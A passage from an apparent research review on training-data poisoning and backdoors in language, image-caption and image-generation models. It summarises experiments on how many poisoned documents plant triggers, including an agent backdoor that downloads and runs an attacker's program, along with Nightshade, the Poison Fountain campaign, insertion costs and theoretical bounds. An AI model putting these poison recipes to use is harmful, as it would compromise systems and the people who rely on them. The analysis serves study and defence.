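The effect was even larger in a language model with 8 billion parameters. Clarke and colleagues tried to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. Five thousand poisoned examples on their own had no effect, even with longer training, but adding 100,000 similar clean examples brought the success rate to 72%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Even with 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour.

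### How long the backdoor lasts

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor may be too small to make it last through further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In Llama models poisoned at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

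They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and a larger set nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. Their results therefore don't show that 250 documents would leave a working backdoor in a finished commercial product.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could last through a full training process. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used three more stages of clean training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

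At ε = 0.1%, this trigger made the 4-billion-parameter model issue the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Since all three trained on the same amount of data, the difference comes from model size. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rate in the largest model was only 10.5%. The poisons behind the 92.7% result were documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced a rate of only 3.2%.

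Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller budget, in a single run with the weaker trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the harmful command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run at ε = 0.1%. The backdoor barely worked, even with ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The two budgets are similar in tokens, though, at about 500,000 and 420,000 respectively. The studies also differ in the target behaviour, the measure of success and the later training, so we can't tell which of these made the attack harder.

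Larger models can retain less of the poison's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) used poisons that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift in preference, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A backdoor may survive this tuning better because ordinary instruction data rarely contains its trigger, but neither team tested this directly. None of these 2026 experiments used a model larger than Souly and colleagues' largest, which had 13 billion parameters.

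### Pictures with captions

Four years before the experiments on language models, Carlini and Terzis found that a fixed number of poisoned examples could work across a wide range of dataset sizes. They studied contrastive learning, which jointly trains an image network and a text network to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared feature space. To classify a picture, the model compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

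For a targeted attack, the attacker added the chosen picture to the training data several times, each time with a different false caption. The captions had to vary because training could otherwise reduce the loss by moving the caption towards the picture without moving the picture. Three poisons among 3 million pairs succeeded 40% of the time, where the attacker's chosen answer was one of 1,000 possible classes. On a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisons succeeded only 20% of the time, even though the poisoned fraction was the same. Neither the fraction nor the number of poisons therefore predicts success across datasets, though with 32 models per test, some of the gap may be chance.

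In one backdoor experiment, the poisoned examples were various pictures with a small checkerboard patch and captions from the target class. The experiment varied the dataset size and measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the network's representations of two patched pictures were. With 300 poisons, the backdoor was equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 image-caption pairs or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million. More clean data can therefore weaken an attack with few poisons, even if it doesn't affect a larger one. Network size also mattered. The backdoor never worked in a network with 1 million parameters, worked erratically at 5 million and worked reliably at 30 million.

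Shan and colleagues tried to change a concept that image generators had already learned, for example by making them draw a cat whenever a prompt contained the word "dog". The poisoned images have to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs, but these are a small part of any general dataset. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1% of the captions contained "dog", and more than 92% of the nouns the researchers checked each appeared in less than 0.04%.

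The first attack used mismatched pairs, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A generator trained from scratch on a million pairs had an average of 2,260 clean examples related to each targeted word. Adding 500 mismatched pairs made it draw the wrong thing 77% of the time according to an automatic classifier and 82% according to human judges. The poisons made up 0.05% of the whole dataset (ε) but 18% of the examples related to the word. This within-concept rate corresponds to a classifier's within-class rate.

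Nightshade, their improved attack, is clean-label. It applies feature collision to real, accurately captioned pictures of dogs, so that the generator's image network represents them as it would cats. The attacker also picks captions that focus on the targeted word and makes the network represent all the pictures as the same kind of cat, so that the poisons reinforce one another. Fifty poisoned pictures achieved a success rate of 70–80%. In these tests the attacker had access to the target model's own image network, though Shan and colleagues report that the poisons also transferred well to other models.

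For a success rate above 90%, the number of poisoned examples needed was about 2% of the number of clean examples of the concept, so it grew in proportion to the clean data. In language models, the number needed stays nearly constant. A made-up trigger phrase rarely appears in clean text, so adding clean text does little to weaken the backdoor, whereas every added picture of a dog trains the image generator on what a dog looks like.

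The 2% rule may not apply when a developer updates an existing generator. Shan and colleagues added 750 mismatched pairs to an update of 100,000 new pairs, and the attack succeeded 85% of the time. The generators had already learned each targeted concept from 986,000 related examples on average, so the 2% rule would have required almost 20,000 mismatched pairs. Clean data from earlier training evidently protects a model much less than clean data in the same update.

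Many narrow attacks can also add up to general damage. After Shan and colleagues attacked 250 words in one generator, it could no longer produce meaningful images for any prompt. At 100 poisons per word, that would add 25,000 poisons to an update of 100,000 clean pairs, or one for every four clean pairs.

### Lowering quality in general

An indiscriminate attack has to compete with all the clean data at once. Shan and colleagues cite earlier work that found such attacks on neural networks needed to poison about 20% of the training set. They also cite 5% for backdoors, but several backdoors in the table needed less than a hundredth of that. Such thresholds describe the attacks researchers had tried at the time, and a better attack could lower them.

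The first-order shift from the section on false labels, −εH⁻¹g, helps to explain why small rates do little general damage. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from it raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the distance:

increase in clean loss ≈ (ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹g.

Cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% should therefore cut the damage a hundredfold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that damage grows with the square of ε in general when the loss is smooth and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum.

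They then trained language models on data with randomly chosen poison and measured how much perplexity on clean text rose. The relative increase did follow a power law, Cε^a, but the exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. To explain this, Halder and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model in which rare, extreme inputs carry much of the information and the learner clips extreme values. The less it clips, the more it learns from those inputs, but the more the poison can affect it.

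In this simplified model, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the numbers of examples and parameters grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/q when examples far outnumber parameters. The value of q is larger when extreme inputs are rarer. For q = 3, a tenfold cut in ε would reduce the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 22-fold in the second. Low poisoning rates could therefore do more harm than they would under the square law. The link between this model and real language models is still a hypothesis, and the researchers used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies do.

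In Hu and colleagues' experiments, backdoors had little effect on general performance. Their 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks when trained with 0.1% poison and 58.3% without it. These poisons were not designed to lower accuracy, and ones that were might do so, but the result shows that poisoned text does not lower overall quality just by being in the training data.

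### Can an outsider insert that many?

Poisoning an image collection can cost little. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined the purchase of expired web domains described at the start of the report. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), which cites that paper, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost about $60. That share contains over a hundred times as many images as Carlini and Terzis needed for their backdoor.

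For text, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues considered an attacker who edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini team's estimate that such an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection for language models. But Wikipedia's share of training data varies. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, most of which come from general web pages.

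Graf and colleagues estimated how much text an attacker could get into training data through public comment sections. They replaced existing comments with poison in pages that a web crawler had already collected, so they did not have to post anything. They then ran the pages through the same kind of extraction and filtering that developers use. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13%.

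At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned examples into the training data. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents would need nearly 400 million pages, even if each comment counted as a whole document.

The estimate leaves out some obstacles. The simulation replaced comments already on the pages, so it does not account for moderators and spam filters that would have removed new ones. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisons averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poison than 250 of those documents. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish poisons but preserved about two thirds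 of the false or slanted claims. They also found that online advertisements would not work for poisoning, because the text the crawler extracts does not include them.

In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data where AI companies' crawlers will find them. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the group's wish to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies and that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore adds that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter the data out.

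The news summary *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* traces the Poison Fountain campaign to an Anthropic paper from October 2025, evidently the one by Souly and colleagues, some of whom work there. In that paper, 250 poisoned documents made models produce gibberish only after a trigger, and the models otherwise wrote normally. The summary instead describes the finding as showing that a few documents can degrade a model's quality. Poison Fountain aims to cause indiscriminate damage, so the figure of 250 doesn't indicate how much buggy code it would need.

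Planted text can change an AI product's output without affecting the model's training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that online groups once got a false claim that President Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Such a summary can draw on web pages fetched at the time of the search. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that planted five documents per question for a model to retrieve and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

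## Why can so few examples be enough?

A few poisoned examples can determine how a model treats one kind of input if the clean data contain few examples of that kind. In a training set of a million images, for example, most images may have little effect on how the model classifies a stop sign in thick fog.

### Outnumbering the clean data in one place

Take two classes, 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the density of the clean data at input x, meaning how common inputs like x are, and let η(x) be the probability that such an input belongs to class 1. The attacker adds poisons with density q(x), all labelled 0, at poisoning rate ε. Near x, the combined data then contain

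class 1: (1 − ε) p(x) η(x)

class 0: (1 − ε) p(x) (1 − η(x)) + ε q(x).

A learner that picks the more common label at every point chooses class 1 on clean data wherever η(x) is above one half. The poisons flip that choice when

ε q(x) > (1 − ε) p(x) (2η(x) − 1).

The right-hand side is the lead that class 1 has over class 0 among the clean examples near x. The poisons only have to exceed this lead, and since the attacker chooses q, he can put them all where p is small.

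Suppose a training set has a million examples and ε is 0.1%, so 1,000 are poisons. The attacker labels all 1,000 as class 0 and puts them in a region that holds 0.05% of the clean data, or about 500 examples. If η is 0.95 there, about 475 of the clean examples belong to class 1 and 25 to class 0. Adding the poisons lowers the probability of class 1 in the region from 0.95 to 475/1,500, or about 0.32, so the learner predicts class 0. Anything over 450 poisons would have been enough. If the attacker had spread the poisons in the same pattern as the clean data, ε would have had to be above 47% to flip the prediction there.

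The rule also gives the fraction of the training set, one third, that the attacker needed when the builders clipped the inputs on the line. Half the clean data lay at x = 1, all of it in the positive class, so ε must exceed (1 − ε)/2, which means it must exceed 1/3.

For clean-label attacks, the density that matters is in feature space, where a feature-collision poison lies among images of another class and most nearby images have a different label.

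Real networks do not treat each region separately, so the rule is better at explaining why a few poisons can be enough than at predicting how many are needed. Nightshade, the attack on image generators, needed only about 2% as many poisons as there were clean pictures of the targeted concept, whereas simple outvoting would take nearly as many poisons as clean pictures. An attacker can succeed with far fewer by designing each poison to change the parameters more than an ordinary example does. More poisons may be needed if the model is not flexible enough to bend its boundary around them, because clean examples outside the region can then hold the boundary in place.

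### How far average accuracy can fall

The same rule limits the total loss of clean accuracy. Where the poisons flip the answer at x, the loss is p(x)(2η(x) − 1), which must be less than ε q(x)/(1 − ε). Since q adds up to 1 over all inputs, the total loss cannot exceed ε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.1 percentage points at ε = 0.1%. The attack in the example lowers accuracy by less, 0.045 points, because it affects so few inputs.

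Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, arrived at the same limit from the learner's side. In their setting, every time the learner requests an example, there is a probability ε that an adversary may supply anything he likes instead. They proved that a learner can guarantee an error below E only if

ε < E / (1 + E).

A learner that must be 99% accurate cannot tolerate a poisoning rate of 1%, however much data and computing time it has. This is true for nearly any set of candidate rules.

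Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof that amounts to applying the density rule to a single rare point. There are two kinds of input, a common one and a rare one that makes up a share E of the clean data. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one. Each training example comes from the adversary with probability ε, and he always supplies the rare input with the wrong label. If ε = E/(1 + E), correctly labeled examples of the rare input arrive at a rate of (1 − ε)E, which equals ε, so the learner receives both labels equally often whichever rule is true. More data therefore can't show which rule is true, and choosing the wrong one gives an error of E.

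A learner can reach this limit by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the poisoned data. The true rule disagrees only with poisons, so it is wrong on at most a share ε of the data. The chosen rule makes no more mistakes than the true rule, so its error on clean data is at most ε/(1 − ε). According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), no learner that must use a single fixed rule can do better in the worst case. A learner that may answer at random can halve the error, since a coin toss on the rare input is right half the time. The paper gives an algorithm that comes as close to this halved error as desired.

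Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can require an exhaustive search, which can take too much computing time. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a general way to make a fast learner tolerate malicious examples, but only up to a rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the learner would need if none were malicious. For s = 10,000, the limit is roughly 0.1%.

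Ordinary training minimises a smoother loss than the number of mistakes, so the limit of ε/(1 − ε) no longer applies. In the least-squares example, a single poison at x = 50 moved the boundary through the entire positive class. The rule with the fewest mistakes would have misclassified only that poison.

The adversary's power in these proofs comes from choosing where the bad examples go. Diochnos uses this to distinguish poisoning from noise. If labels are flipped at random, at a rate below one half, the true label stays in the majority at every input, and a learner with enough data can still find the right rule. The same is true if an adversary picks the labels but the examples he may relabel are selected at random. If he can also replace the inputs, he can put many false labels on a rare input, and the rate the learner can tolerate drops from nearly 50% to about E.

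### Correct labels and the luck of the draw

Training sets are random samples, and an unlucky sample sometimes produces a model that gets a particular input wrong. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that if this failure already happens with some small probability, an attacker can bring that probability close to 1 by replacing roughly √m of the m training examples, a small share when m is large, with other correctly labelled ones.

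Suppose each of a million training examples independently has a 50% chance of showing some harmless feature, such as a cloudy sky, and the learner misclassifies the target only if more than 501,163 examples show it. The number of cloudy examples has a standard deviation of 500, so the error happens by chance in about 1% of training sets. In about 99% of training sets, the number is above 498,837, and an attacker can cause the error by replacing 2,326 clear-sky examples with cloudy ones, which is 0.23% of the data. With 100 million examples, the attacker would need ten times as many replacements, but these would be only 0.023% of the data.

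The theorem extends this to every learner and every kind of failure, because replacing at most about √m examples in a random sample of independent examples is generally enough to produce any outcome that isn't extremely rare. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that the easiest targets tend to be images that clean networks often get wrong. However, the attacker must know the whole training set before choosing the replacements, and although the theorem proves that suitable replacements exist, they may be hard to find. Mahloujifar and colleagues contrast this attack with earlier ones in which the attacker had to decide what to do with each example before seeing later ones. Those attacks raised the error only in proportion to the share of examples the attacker altered.

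### Why tests on clean data miss the change

In a test set of 10,000 ordinary inputs, about five would come from the region in the first example. The clean model would get almost all of them right and the poisoned model almost none, so the attack would lower accuracy by 0.045 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, the standard error on a test set of this size is about 0.2 points, several times that drop.

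A second reason, which applies even when the poisons move the whole boundary, is that the parameters shift in proportion to ε, while the clean loss generally rises only with ε², as earlier sections showed. In the example with points on a line, five false labels at x = 1 lower the model's score there from 1 to 0.82, and one false label lowers it to 0.96. The mean squared error on the clean points rises from zero to 0.0165 with five poisons and to 0.0008 with one. Using a fifth as many poisons thus reduces the score shift to a little over a fifth, but the error to about a twentieth. Accuracy stays at 100% in both cases. The shift in its score can therefore change the class of a target close to the boundary long before the average loss rises noticeably.

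Halder and colleagues state when this holds. The losses on the clean data and on the poison must be smooth enough to equal their Taylor series near the clean solution. The clean solution must be a true minimum, where the slope is zero and the loss curves upward in every direction. The loss on the clean test data must also be at a minimum there, and ε must be sufficiently small. A deep network rarely meets all these conditions, because its loss is almost flat in some directions and because developers stop training before the slope reaches zero. If some slope remains, the clean loss can change in proportion to ε itself.

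Their language-model runs, in which the damage did not follow the square law, suggest that this matters. The models had 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. Each poison was a chat exchange in which the user's message was a trigger and the reply was gibberish or French. The researchers compared each poisoned model with a clean model that had the same architecture and was trained on the same amount of text with the same schedule.

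The fitted exponents started near 1 instead of 2, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. With an exponent of 1, a tenfold cut in ε reduces the damage only tenfold, so light poisoning could be easier to detect from clean loss than the square law implies. A developer would still need an identical clean model for comparison, and can't train one without knowing which examples are poisoned.

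### One poison in an unused direction

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues took the idea of sparse regions to its extreme. They proved that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor if its input vector is long enough and points in a direction that the clean data barely use. For an image, a long vector means very large pixel values.

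For linear classification, the learner chooses weights f to minimise

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x),

where y is +1 or −1 and C sets how much the training errors count against the penalty on large weights. At the minimum, f is C times a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. An example with a signed margin below 1 has full weight in that sum, and one with a margin above 1 has none.

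The attacker picks a random direction and places one poison there, with length r and the label +1. Let R be the greatest length of any of the n clean inputs, and let τ be a bound on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any of them. If training left the poison with a margin below 1, the poison's own term would add Cr² to its score, while all the clean examples together could subtract at most CnτRr. The attacker makes r so large that

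Cr² − CnτRr > 1.

The score would then exceed 1, which is a contradiction, so training must give the poison a score of at least 1. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B times the poison to a test input, where B is the largest absolute score that the model gives any clean input. The total score is then at least −B + B = 0, so the classifier answers +1.

The proof relies on the fact that a random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to everything else, which keeps τ small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and with 50,000 images τ has to be about 0.09 for the guarantee to hold 95% of the time. Even then, the guarantee requires the poison to be more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean image.

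If the clean data are always zero in some direction, as with a pixel that is black in every photograph, the clean examples cannot counteract the poison there. A poison of length just above 1/√C is then enough, and the attack always succeeds. Peinemann and colleagues also proved that in this case the best poisoned linear model gives exactly the same predictions on clean data as the best clean one, which is the density rule with p equal to zero. The single poison at x = 50 on the line ruined the classifier because it lay in the direction that separates the classes. It would have left clean accuracy unchanged if it had been in an unused direction.

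The attacker doesn't need to see any training examples, but he needs to know R, n, C, B, the training algorithm and the type of model. He must be free to choose every number in the poison and its label. For neural networks, he also needs a bound on how quickly the model's output changes near the poison. The proof for networks assumes very wide layers, no bias terms, and weights that stay close to their random starting values. It doesn't cover networks that learn new features, because their weights move farther.

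In experiments on five classification datasets, a single poisoned example made the models assign the attacker's class to every test input that carried the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly at most. Poisons much shorter than the theorem requires worked. On CIFAR-10, where the models had to tell vehicles from animals, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image. But the trigger was about four times that length, so a triggered image would probably contain pixel values that no camera produces. The researchers say they did not analyse whether a defender could detect the attack. A simple check on the range of the inputs would stop the version of the attack that the theorem guarantees.

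### How strong must the trigger be?

An attacker with fewer poisoned examples can compensate with a stronger trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger the trigger must be in a simple model where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The attacker moves a small share of one class's points a distance α in the trigger's direction and gives them the other class's label. This direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so the trigger would not affect the decisions of a model trained on clean data.

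If the model's features are fixed and training sets only the weights of a linear classifier, the poisons give the trigger's direction a weight proportional to εα. A triggered test input lies a distance α along that direction, so the trigger changes its score by an amount proportional to εα². Keeping the success rate constant as ε falls therefore requires

α ∝ ε^(−1/2).

To represent a model that learns its features, Seddik and Seddik add the square of one feature and line that feature up with the trigger. The poisons give the squared term a coefficient proportional to εα², and the squared feature of a triggered input is itself proportional to α². The change in score is now proportional to εα⁴, which gives

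α ∝ ε^(−1/4).

The table gives the trigger strength needed for 90% success, according to their formulas for very small ε. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the clean data in the trigger's direction (T = 1 in their notation). Each class centre lies 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint (S = 1.5), which gives a clean accuracy of 93%. They give the poisoning rate as a share of the class that the attacker takes examples from. That class is half the data, so ε is half their figure.

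| Share of source class poisoned | ε | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 251 | 19 |

If an attacker inserts a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong when the model's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong when they are learned. At such low poisoning rates, no trigger succeeds more than about 98.5% of the time, because the clean data limit how far the poisoned examples can move the classifier. With either fixed or learned features, accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to ε².

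Because a trigger's size is measured in standard deviations of the clean data, a smaller absolute change is enough in directions where those data vary little. The paper's text states the reverse, that a smaller change is enough in directions of large variance, but this contradicts its own formula for T. Earlier work that Peinemann and colleagues cite also found that, for Gaussian data, the direction of smallest variance suits a backdoor best.

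The evidence for the exponents is limited. Seddik and Seddik measured the average and covariance of real images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, then trained on 10,000 artificial points drawn from Gaussian distributions with those statistics. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4, but this mainly confirms the algebra. They also set the learned feature to the trigger's direction in advance. When they let gradient descent find the feature, its overlap with that direction was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. In a separate experiment, a neural network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger than one with fixed features at every poisoning rate they tried. This result supports the general claim better than it supports the exact exponent.

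### Does this explain the constant count?

Seddik and Seddik present their law as the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes, but the law does not predict this finding. The poisoned share of the data fell about 22-fold between the smallest and the largest model. With a fixed number of poisons, the trigger would have had to become 4.7 times as strong under the first law and 2.2 times as strong under the second. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, so both laws require the same poisoned share ε at every size, and the largest model should have needed about 5,500 documents instead of 250. Learning features reduces how much stronger the trigger must be at a low poisoning rate, but the number of poisons needed with a given trigger still grows with the corpus.

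In this model, the clean data vary in the trigger's direction, so each additional clean example adds some resistance to the backdoor. As the preceding section noted, a made-up phrase meets hardly any resistance. The same was true of the trigger in the small backdoor model from the section on triggers. It took seven dirty-label poisons to make that trigger effective, however many clean images without the trigger the training set contained.

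The one-poison theorem has the same property in an unused direction, where the required length of 1/√C does not depend on n. This holds because C multiplies the sum of the losses. If a developer averages the losses instead, C shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the penalty on large weights becomes relatively stronger, and the required length grows with √n.

Language models learn by gradient descent, usually passing through most of their data only once or a few times. Each batch containing a poisoned example produces an update that moves the model towards the backdoor, and the size of that update does not depend on how much clean text comes before or after. If later clean text does little to reverse these updates, their number matters more than the poisoned share of the corpus. This would explain why the backdoor appeared at a similar number of poisoned examples in models of different sizes. This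 explanation is still a conjecture for language models, and clean training does slowly weaken backdoors, so the number needed is unlikely to stay constant at every scale.

### Rare examples and spare capacity

A training method could resist poisoning by ignoring small groups of examples that disagree with the rest of the data, but clean data contain such groups too. Suppose a tenth of the photographs in a collection are unusual, each the only one of its kind, such as a bird seen from directly below. Similar photographs will appear after training, and a model that ignored the unusual examples would get many of them wrong. High accuracy therefore requires letting a single example determine how the model classifies similar inputs. A poisoned example then has the same influence if few other training examples resemble it.

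If a model needed ten consistent examples before learning an exception, an attacker would have to insert at least ten poisoned examples, but the model would also lose accuracy on every legitimate kind of input with fewer than ten examples. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the same ability that lets a model do well on rare inputs. Large networks evidently have this ability, since they can fit even completely random labels.

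To store an exception, a model also needs capacity that its main task does not use. Peinemann and colleagues summarise a theorem by Manoj and Blum (2021), which shows that a backdoor requires this excess capacity in a two-class problem with roughly balanced classes. Linear classifiers have it whenever the clean data fill only some of the available dimensions, and an attacker can then place the trigger in the unused ones.

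The number of poisons in Manoj and Blum's guarantee does not grow with the amount of clean data. It is on the order of

(d + 1 + log(1/δ)) / a,

where d is the number of input dimensions, δ is the probability that the attack fails, and a is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. For images of 3,072 numbers and a = 5%, that comes to about 61,000 poisons, give or take a constant factor, which is more than the whole CIFAR-10 training set. A count can thus be constant without being small. Other guarantees that Peinemann and colleagues review contain a factor of 1/ε, which for one poison among n examples is n, so they promise almost nothing. Practical attacks often succeed with far fewer poisons than such theorems can guarantee.

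### When a small budget cannot work

Some outcomes are out of reach below a certain poisoning rate, however well the attacker designs his poisons. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero. For the learner to end up with parameters θ* that the attacker wants, the poisons must cancel the pull of the clean data at θ*:

(1 − ε)∇L(θ*) + ε∇Lₚ(θ*) = 0.

If the clean gradient at θ* has length G and no permitted poison can have a gradient longer than M, this is possible only if

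ε ≥ G / (G + M).

In logistic regression without an intercept, the gradient of one example is never longer than its input. For images of 784 pixels between 0 and 1, the maximum gradient length M is therefore at most 28. If the clean gradient at the attacker's preferred model has a length of 2, the attacker must poison a share ε of at least 2/30, or 6.7%, of the training data. If the builders reject any input longer than 10, the minimum rises to 2/12, or 17%.

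The inequality helps explain why a targeted attack needs far fewer poisoned examples than an indiscriminate one. A model that differs from the clean one only near a single target has a clean gradient close to zero, so the inequality allows a very small ε. A model that misclassifies much of the clean data usually has a large clean gradient, because all the misclassified examples push training away from that model. The bound is only a necessary condition. Meeting it does not guarantee that suitable poisons exist, or that a deep network with many solutions would reach θ* in training. When training stops early, the bound is approximate because some gradient remains.

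For linear models, the number of examples an attacker needs also depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the range of inputs that the builders accept, as the points on the line showed. This may be why Costa and colleagues' attack did so much more damage on spam data than on breast-cancer data. Their attack was approximate, however, so the smaller effect on the breast-cancer data does not prove that those data are safe at that poisoning rate.

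## What does poisoning do to a model's confidence?

Poisoned training examples can change a model's confidence in an answer even when there are too few of them to change the answer itself. This matters when people act on that confidence, such as when a hospital asks a doctor to check only the scans its model is unsure about.

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the class it chooses. The model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compute

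ECE = Σ (nᵢ/n) × |accuracy in bin i − average confidence in bin i|,

where nᵢ of the n predictions fall in bin i.

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 54 right, then makes 40 with 65% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Overall accuracy is 84% and average confidence is 83%. Comparing only those two averages would miss most of the error, because the model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

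### Calibrated to the wrong data

With enough data, a flexible model trained with cross-entropy learns how often each label occurs among similar training examples. If an attacker has poisoned those examples, the model's confidence will match the label frequencies in the poisoned data.

Take two classes, and let the attacker flip a share ε of the labels at random. Where a clean model would have a confidence of c, the share of training labels that agree with its answer becomes

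c′ = (1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c) = c − ε(2c − 1).

As long as ε is below one half, c′ stays above one half, so the model's answers and its clean accuracy do not change. With ε = 10% and c = 95%, confidence falls to 86%. The model is right on 95% of clean inputs, which gives an ECE of 0.09. On held-out examples from the poisoned data, 86% of the labels agree with the model's answers. This matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. A developer who tests the model on data from the poisoned source will therefore not detect that it is underconfident on clean inputs.

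Concentrated poisons, by contrast, can sharply lower a model's confidence in one region before they change its answer there. In the preceding section's example of the density rule, a region held 500 of a million training examples, 95% of them in class 1, and the attacker added 1,000 poisons labelled class 0. If he adds only 400 (ε = 0.04%), 475 of the 900 labels in the region still belong to class 1, so the model keeps the right answer but its confidence drops from 95% to 53%. With all 1,000 poisons, it chooses class 0 with 68% confidence and is right on only 5% of the clean inputs in the region.

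This gap of 63 points adds at most about 0.0003 to the ECE, because the region holds only 0.05% of the clean data. The gap could even lower the ECE if the model is slightly underconfident on the ordinary predictions in the bin around 68%, because the two errors would partly cancel.

*Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a dishonest model owner who lowers the model's confidence in a chosen region while keeping accuracy high, in order to discriminate while appearing cautious. The paper proposes an audit of calibration error, which can detect this only if the reference data cover that region. The owner changes the loss function, so the attack is not data poisoning, but according to the paper, flipped labels or noisy inputs might have a similar effect.

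Correct labels can distort confidence too. Suppose the classes are hard to tell apart in some region, and 300 of its 500 training examples belong to class 1. An attacker adds 500 more examples from the region, all correctly labeled class 1. The model's confidence there rises from 60% to 80%, while its accuracy on clean inputs stays at 60%. The ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can't show whether false labels or a biased selection of true ones caused it.

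### Ordinary, targeted and triggered inputs

In the small backdoor model from the section on triggers, ten dirty-label poisons make the model assign a triggered image from another class to the attacker's class with 64% confidence. A hundred poisons raise that confidence to 94%, though ten were already enough for the attack to work. Without the trigger, confidence in the right class stays at 95%, because this model holds the natural scores fixed. Real networks seem to show the same pattern on triggered images. *CUBA* (2025) reports that backdoored models tend to be overconfident on them.

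A targeted attack may concern a single input, and the model's confidence on that input has almost no effect on an average over thousands. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that their attack did not degrade performance on other inputs, but they judged this by accuracy, which would not reveal a shift in confidence.

An attacker can also target the confidence itself. A good model has low confidence on an input that belongs to none of its classes, and therefore rejects it. In *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning* (2023), correctly labelled poisons created a false region of high confidence around such an input without degrading the model's overall performance. The experiments covered image benchmarks and the detection of misinformation about COVID-19.

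### How thin the evidence is

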